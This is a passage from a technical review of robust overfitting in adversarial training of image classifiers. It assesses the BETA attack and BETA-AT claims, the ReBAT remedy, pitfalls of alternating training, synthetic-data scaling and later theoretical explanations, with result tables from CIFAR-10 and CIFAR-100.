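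AutoAttack was stronger than BETA on all nine. Yet Robey and colleagues state in the abstract, which they kept for the ICLR version, that the method "matches and in some cases outperforms state-of-the-art attacks". The results on the smaller networks partly support this claim if APGD alone counts as state of the art, since BETA gave a lower accuracy than APGD on 6 of the 14 checkpoints. All six are from the baseline methods, and two of them are the last PGD-AT and MART checkpoints, where the APGD scores are suspect. None of the experiments shows BETA outperforming AutoAttack.

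However, AutoAttack took on average 5.11 times as long as BETA to test the RobustBench networks. This makes BETA useful for frequent checks during development, where an error of a tenth of a point hardly matters. AutoAttack is still the safer choice for a final result, because its extra searches found a few more errors and its other attacks can succeed when one type of search fails.

BETA's speed advantage over AutoAttack comes at least partly from running fewer steps and only one type of attack. In *A message to the AC*, Robey and colleagues also reported that BETA was more than 4.5 times as fast as targeted APGD. If both attacks took 30 steps for each of nine classes, they needed about the same number of gradient computations, so the difference must come from the software or different settings. The published paper includes the comparison with AutoAttack but omits this one.

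The paper's discussion of related work describes BETA as "roughly five times as effective as AutoAttack", but the timing experiment supports only the claim that it is five times as fast. Measured by accuracy, BETA was slightly less effective.

### The dissertation and independent checks

The paper won the best-paper award at AdvML-Frontiers, a 2023 workshop on adversarial machine learning, according to EPFL's *Best paper award for LIONS @ AdvML-Frontiers'23* (2023). Robey's dissertation, dated 2024 but available online only from September 2025, includes the paper as its third chapter. The chapter adds a discussion of the extra computation and a list of future work, but no experiments. It keeps both results tables unchanged, including the APGD scores for the last PGD-AT and MART checkpoints, as well as the sentence about BETA being five times as effective.

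The paper links to no code, and searches for its title found no public repository or independent reproduction of the BETA-AT results, though either could exist under another name. The evidence that BETA-AT prevents the late decline therefore comes from the three training runs by Robey and colleagues. Repeating the ten-step run with several random seeds and testing both checkpoints with AutoAttack would show whether the result is stable and whether the unexplained APGD scores affect it.

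## Rival explanations and remedies, 2023 to 2026

Robey and colleagues blamed robust overfitting on the shared loss. In the same year, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, blamed it on the learning rate. They also treated adversarial training as a game, but they kept the cross-entropy attacker and studied how strong each player was. They argued that robust overfitting begins when the trainer becomes too strong for the attacker.

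### A game that loses its balance

They start by distinguishing robust from non-robust features. A non-robust feature is a pattern that helps predict the class of a clean image but that an attacker can add or remove within the budget. For example, if cats tend to have a certain faint texture, an attacker can add that texture to a picture of a dog, and the network may classify the dog as a cat.

At a high learning rate, each update moves the weights too far for the network to fit fine detail around single images. The network resists attacks only where it can rely on robust features, and many attacks on the training images keep succeeding. When the learning rate drops, the network can bend its decision boundary around individual images. It learns to correctly label a dog image to which an attack has added cat texture, and so learns to associate that texture with "dog". This association is false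 for new images. An attacker can then make the network label a new picture of a cat as "dog" by strengthening a texture that cats already have, which is easier than adding the features of a dog.

Wang and colleagues tested the role of learning rate drops in robust overfitting by training a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 for up to 1,000 epochs. The network overfitted with the usual tenfold drops at epochs 100 and 150, but robust test accuracy stayed level to the end when the rate was fixed at 0.1. Overfitting followed the first drop regardless of when it came, and larger drops made it worse. This fits the cases in which Rice and colleagues saw overfitting without a drop, because the learning rate in those cases was already low.

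In a second test, Wang and colleagues looked for the memorisation directly. They collected attacked training images that had fooled the network at epoch 60 and showed them to networks from epoch 150 onwards. The later networks correctly labelled fewer than 25% of these images without the drop and most of them with it, but this improvement did not make the networks more robust on test images.

The account also predicts that if attacks often made the network label training images of dogs as cats before the drop, attacks on test images should more often make it label cats as dogs afterwards. Across class pairs, the correlation between the frequencies of these two errors rose steadily after the drop and stayed near zero when there was no drop. This prediction is more specific than the claim that networks memorise, but classes that look alike might also become easier to confuse in both directions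 for some other reason.

Wang and colleagues then varied the training attack from no attack to PGD-25 with a perturbation budget of 20/255. Overfitting grew with the budget up to about 10/255 and shrank beyond it. The decline at large budgets was new, but the rise at smaller ones was already known, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also reports milder overfitting at 2/255 than at larger budgets up to 8/255. Wang and colleagues explain that a weak attacker adds few non-robust features for the network to memorise, while a very strong one adds features that even the slower-moving trainer cannot fit. This is plausible, but without a separate measure of the balance between attacker and trainer, it does not predict where the peak should be.

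### ReBAT and the other remedies compared

Their remedy, rebalanced adversarial training (ReBAT), limits the trainer in two ways. The learning rate drops by a smaller factor, and the loss has an extra term:

$$-\log p_y(x') + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\Vert\,\bar p(x')\big).$$

Here $\bar p$ is the prediction of a second network whose weights are a moving average of the first network's weights. The extra term penalises the first network for departing from the averaged one, which changes slowly. Averaging alone does not stop the decline, but in ReBAT the averaged network stabilises the first network, which in turn stabilises the average.

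A variant called ReBAT++ also strengthens the attacker after the learning rate drops. In trials with attack budgets of 10/255, 12/255 and 16/255 after the drop, a stronger attacker reduced overfitting, but at 16/255 the network became less robust because it could no longer learn useful features.

Wang and colleagues compared these methods with earlier remedies over 200 epochs. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, first for the best checkpoint and then for the last. The Wide ResNet-34-10 is the larger of the two networks.

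| Training method | CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 (%) | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34-10 (%) | CIFAR-100, PreAct ResNet-18 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 47.51 → 42.31 | 51.94 → 45.87 | 24.84 → 19.80 |
| TRADES | 48.09 → 46.40 | 52.76 → 45.62 | 24.21 → 23.06 |
| Weight averaging | 49.89 → 43.83 | 52.65 → 46.34 | 25.83 → 20.51 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 49.82 → 49.37 | 53.59 → 53.55 | 25.66 → 25.65 |
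| Temporal ensembling | 50.12 → 49.09 | 52.88 → 50.56 | 25.84 → 24.99 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 50.09 → 49.85 | 53.32 → 53.38 | 25.16 → 25.01 |
| MLCAT, perturbed weights | 50.70 → 50.32 | 54.65 → 54.56 | 25.66 → 25.28 |
| ReBAT | 51.13 → 51.22 | 54.78 → 54.80 | 27.60 → 27.29 |
| ReBAT++ | 51.49 → 51.39 | 54.80 → 54.91 | 27.49 → 27.33 |

The MLCAT scores on the smaller CIFAR-10 network are identical to those Yu and colleagues published, so they probably come from that earlier paper rather than a new run. ReBAT's lead over the best earlier methods on CIFAR-10 is small, but its lead over PGD-AT at the last checkpoint is almost nine points on both networks. ReBAT is somewhat less accurate than PGD-AT on clean images. On the smaller network, the last PGD-AT checkpoint classified 84.67% of them correctly, against 81.91% for ReBAT and 78.85% for ReBAT++.

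ReBAT also benefited from longer training when combined with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels. When Wang and colleagues extended training from 200 to 500 epochs, final accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.22% to 51.32%. With CutMix and plain weight averaging, it rose only from 49.59% to 49.70%.

### What remains of the 2023 claim

Robey and colleagues called robust overfitting "an artifact of the use of improper surrogates" and added that a correct formulation is enough to solve it. The table's results are hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the first claim. Adversarial weight perturbation loses only 0.24 points between checkpoints on the smaller CIFAR-10 network, although its attacker and trainer share one cross-entropy loss. ReBAT loses nothing. Its game is not strictly zero-sum, because the trainer's loss has an extra term that the attacker's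 objective leaves out, as in MART, but the attacker still maximises cross-entropy, the objective that Robey and colleagues considered improper.

The run with a fixed learning rate is stronger evidence against the surrogate-loss explanation. It used the same surrogate loss and the same attack for 1,000 epochs, and its robust test accuracy did not decline. So the surrogate loss is not sufficient to cause robust overfitting, which can be prevented without replacing that loss.

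Both results are compatible with a weaker version of the claim. The mismatch between cross-entropy and the 0-1 loss could still contribute to robust overfitting once the learning rate is low, and the other remedies could be interrupting the process at a later stage. Neither result weakens the second part of the claim, that changing the formulation is enough. BETA-AT showed almost no late decline in its three runs on CIFAR-10, but those runs do not establish which of BETA's differences from PGD was responsible.

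### Attack strength as an alternative

BETA-AT might work by restoring the balance between attacker and trainer. On Robey and colleagues' best PGD-AT checkpoint, ten-step BETA found about three more errors per hundred images than PGD-10 within the same budget. A more effective attack should produce examples that are harder to memorise after the learning rate drops, whatever objective the attack maximises.

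The five-step version of BETA-AT doesn't fit this reading well. Its training attack was probably weaker than PGD-10, yet this version barely declined either. Attack strength could still explain the result if weak attacks also cause less overfitting, as in the curve that Wang and colleagues found. But it would then explain either outcome, so it is a poor explanation until someone measures attack strength independently.

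"Stronger" is also ambiguous here, since it can mean causing more errors or producing a higher cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues strengthened their attacker by enlarging its budget, which can raise both. An exact margin attacker finds every possible error but never produces a higher cross-entropy, the trainer's own loss, than an exact cross-entropy attacker. Real attacks are not exact, so BETA's nine searches might still reach a higher cross-entropy than PGD's single search. Recording each method's average loss and robust training accuracy would show whether they do.

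The following runs would separate the possible causes. Each attack takes ten steps, and the last gradient computation updates the weights.

| Training attack on CIFAR-10 | Gradient computations per image | Change from PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 on cross-entropy | 11 | none |
| One attack on the largest negative margin | 11 | objective only |
| Nine cross-entropy attacks from random starts, keeping the highest loss | 91 | amount of search |
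| Nine targeted cross-entropy attacks, keeping the highest loss | 91 | amount of search and targeting |
| BETA | 91 | amount of search, targeting and objective |

In the fourth row, each attack raises the probability of one wrong class, and the model trains on whichever result has the highest ordinary cross-entropy. Like BETA, this method tries every wrong class, but it still chooses examples by the training loss. If the late decline persists in the third row but disappears in the fourth, the targeting matters and extra search alone is not enough to prevent the decline. All the runs need the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and test attacks.

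They also need several random seeds, because the differences between the middle rows could be much smaller than the contrast between PGD-AT and BETA-AT.

A dataset with 100 classes would be a sharper test of the objective, because the possible gap between the cross-entropy and margin attackers grows with the number of classes. The PGD-AT results of Wang and colleagues show no simple trend with class count. The decline under AutoAttack was 5.20 points on CIFAR-10, 5.04 on CIFAR-100 and 3.10 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. As a share of the best score, those are falls of 11%, 20% and 18%. The datasets also differ in other ways, including the number of images per class, so only a comparison of attackers within one dataset can isolate the effect. The most informative run would use the single margin attack on CIFAR-100, which would need no more computation than PGD-AT, while full BETA-AT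 would need far more.

### When the players take turns

Alternating between the attacker and the trainer can also fail, even when they share one loss and the attacks are exact. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, studied this procedure for a binary linear classifier. The attacker finds the worst perturbation for the current weights, the trainer finds the best weights for those perturbed examples, and the two steps repeat.

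Suppose one input value averages 0.01 in class 1 and −0.01 in class −1, and the attacker can change it by up to 0.02. If the classifier gives this value a positive weight, the attacker shifts the averages to −0.01 and 0.01. Training on the shifted data makes the weight negative. The attacker then reverses direction, which moves the averages to 0.03 and −0.03, and the next round of training makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues proved that the weight on any such value changes sign every round, and that with enough of these values the classifier never converges.

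Yet the same game has a Nash equilibrium, and its classifier is unique and gives these values no weight. The equilibrium attacker shifts both averages only as far as zero. The trainer then has nothing to learn from the values and ignores them, so the attacker gains nothing by moving them further.

In a synthetic test with 2,000 dimensions, Balcan and colleagues found that alternating training reached 100% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy. When they instead substituted the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss and minimised the result directly, both accuracies were 70%, the best a robust classifier could do on those data. On the MNIST digits 0 and 1, with a perturbation budget of 64/255, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 80% with the direct method and about 20% with the alternating method.

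These failures occur because the trainer responds too fully to a fixed attack. When the trainer took only one gradient step per round on MNIST, the two methods were about equally robust, and the alternating method got worse with each extra step. Ordinary adversarial training also takes one step per batch, so these failures do not carry over directly to deep networks. They also do not match a decline that starts late. They do matter for the choice of objective, because with two classes a margin objective would leave the best attacks unchanged and so would not stop the cycling.

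### More data and larger networks

The remedies so far limit what the trainer can memorise, but another approach is to give it too many images to memorise. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) attributes the weaker results of its own Wide ResNet-28-10 to overfitting on CIFAR-10's limited data, and notes that competing methods avoid this by adding synthetic images, 20 million in one case. A 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images shows the network each image 200 times, for a total of 10 million presentations. With 20 million generated images, a run of the same length need not repeat any.

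Using a larger network does not by itself prevent the decline, as Rice and colleagues had already found. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, PGD-AT lost 6.07 points on the Wide ResNet and 5.20 on the smaller network, while TRADES lost 7.14 and 1.69 points respectively. A larger network can learn more robust features from the same images, but it can also memorise more of those images.

The highest scores come from training large models with generated data. The leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), is a Wide ResNet-94-16 trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack.

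MeanSparse raises the AutoAttack score to 75.28% by adding operators to the same trained network that suppress small variations in its internal features. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names it the most robust of the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models, none of them published after 2024. But RobustBench ranks it second, because a version of APGD adapted to the new operators lowers its accuracy to 73.10%. The 73.71% of the network without MeanSparse is therefore a better estimate of the highest robust accuracy, although 75.28% is the highest AutoAttack score in the 2026 listings. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks the network without MeanSparse first.

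These scores are far above the roughly 45% that BETA-AT reached under APGD, but the networks and training data differ too much for the gap to be evidence about the objective. A fair test would add the same generated images to the training data for both BETA-AT and PGD-AT. If neither then overfitted, BETA-AT's extra computation would lose most of its justification.

More scale may not close the remaining gap. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes work on Wide ResNets with large synthetic datasets in which robust accuracy levelled off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fooled people. A perturbation budget of 8/255 is therefore sometimes large enough to change what a picture appears to show.

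### What later theory says about the cause

Several theoretical papers since 2023 explain a gap between robust performance on training and test data without assuming a mismatch between the attacker's objective and the trainer's. In *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023) split the gap for adversarial training into the gap that ordinary training also has, because the weights fit the particular sample, and a positive term that they call the adversary shift. Adversarial training protects against perturbations of the training images but does not account for chance differences between that sample and the population.

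Bennouna and colleagues' remedy is to make the adversary stronger. Besides perturbing the images, it can reweight them, within a limit set by a parameter $r$. The trainer minimises the worst average loss that this adversary can produce, so the game is still zero-sum. With $n$ training examples, the training loss is an upper bound on the adversarial test loss with probability $1-e^{-rn+O(1)}$. BETA-AT has no such guarantee. Bennouna and colleagues repeated the experiments of Rice and colleagues and reported that the stronger adversary largely prevented robust overfitting.

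A close fit to the training data need not be harmful in itself. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved for two classes that infinitely many networks have almost no adversarial training error and still do well under attack on new data. The result requires well-separated classes, reliable labels and a small attack budget. CIFAR-10 seems to meet the first condition easily. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement showing that images from different classes differ by at least 0.42 in some colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while attacks of 8/255 on both images could close a distance of only 0.06. Their networks minimise an ordinary shared surrogate, so that objective has good solutions as well as bad ones. The theorem does not establish which of them gradient descent will find, and even the good ones make more errors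 under attack than on clean images.

Noisy labels change the picture. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, consider squared error and a function whose output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels, $\hat R_0$ the error on clean training data and $\rho$ the attack budget, the gap between robust test error and robust training error is at least

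$$\sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{\hat R_0}+L\rho\big)^2.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, $\hat R_0 = 0.09$ and $L\rho = 0.1$, the gap is at least 0.09. A function whose training error is below the noise level must do worse on new data. But this lower bound is 0.16 without an attack and shrinks as the attack budget grows, so the result cannot explain why adversarial training overfits more than ordinary training.

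Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the decline to particular images. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks, using six robust training methods with ten random seeds each, and took every network at its most robust epoch. All 60 networks failed on the same 8,979 training images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for Wide ResNet-34-10. Lee and Chung call these images robustly unlearnable, though a larger network can learn many that a smaller one can't.

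Their theory is about a two-layer network that sorts inputs into two classes. Each input contains a signal and random noise. The network can represent the signal in most inputs, but not in a few. The loss on those few remains high, so training keeps pushing the network to fit them, which it can only do by memorising their noise. Eventually the memorised noise outweighs the signal the network learned from the other inputs.

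Lee and Chung study adversarial distillation, in which a student network learns to match a robust teacher's probabilities on attacked images. They prove that if the teacher is confident about an input the student cannot learn, the student memorises it. If the teacher instead gives each of the two classes a probability of one half, a student with a score of zero already matches it, so training on that input does not change the student. Their experiments with real images fit this account. A network overfitted less when it learned from its own best checkpoint and more when it learned from its own last checkpoint.

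A very confident teacher gives almost the same labels as the dataset, so the mechanism should also apply to standard adversarial training. This matters for the 2023 argument because the margin and cross-entropy attackers are equivalent in the model, which has only two classes. If the theory describes real networks, robust overfitting can arise without a mismatch between the objectives.

Two results cast some doubt on the explanation that unlearnable training images cause robust overfitting. Yu and colleagues still saw robust overfitting after they removed the training examples with high losses, which should have included many of the unlearnable ones. Wang and colleagues' Wide ResNet also overfitted slightly more than their smaller network, although large networks have fewer unlearnable images. Larger networks may memorise their unlearnable images more thoroughly, but counting the images does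 not test that.

Adversarial distillation, as Lee and Chung define it, gives the two players different objectives. The attacker maximises the loss for the true label, and the student minimises its loss against the teacher's probabilities. As in ReBAT, the change is on the trainer's side. Neither method gives the attacker a margin to maximise, the change Robey and colleagues thought necessary.
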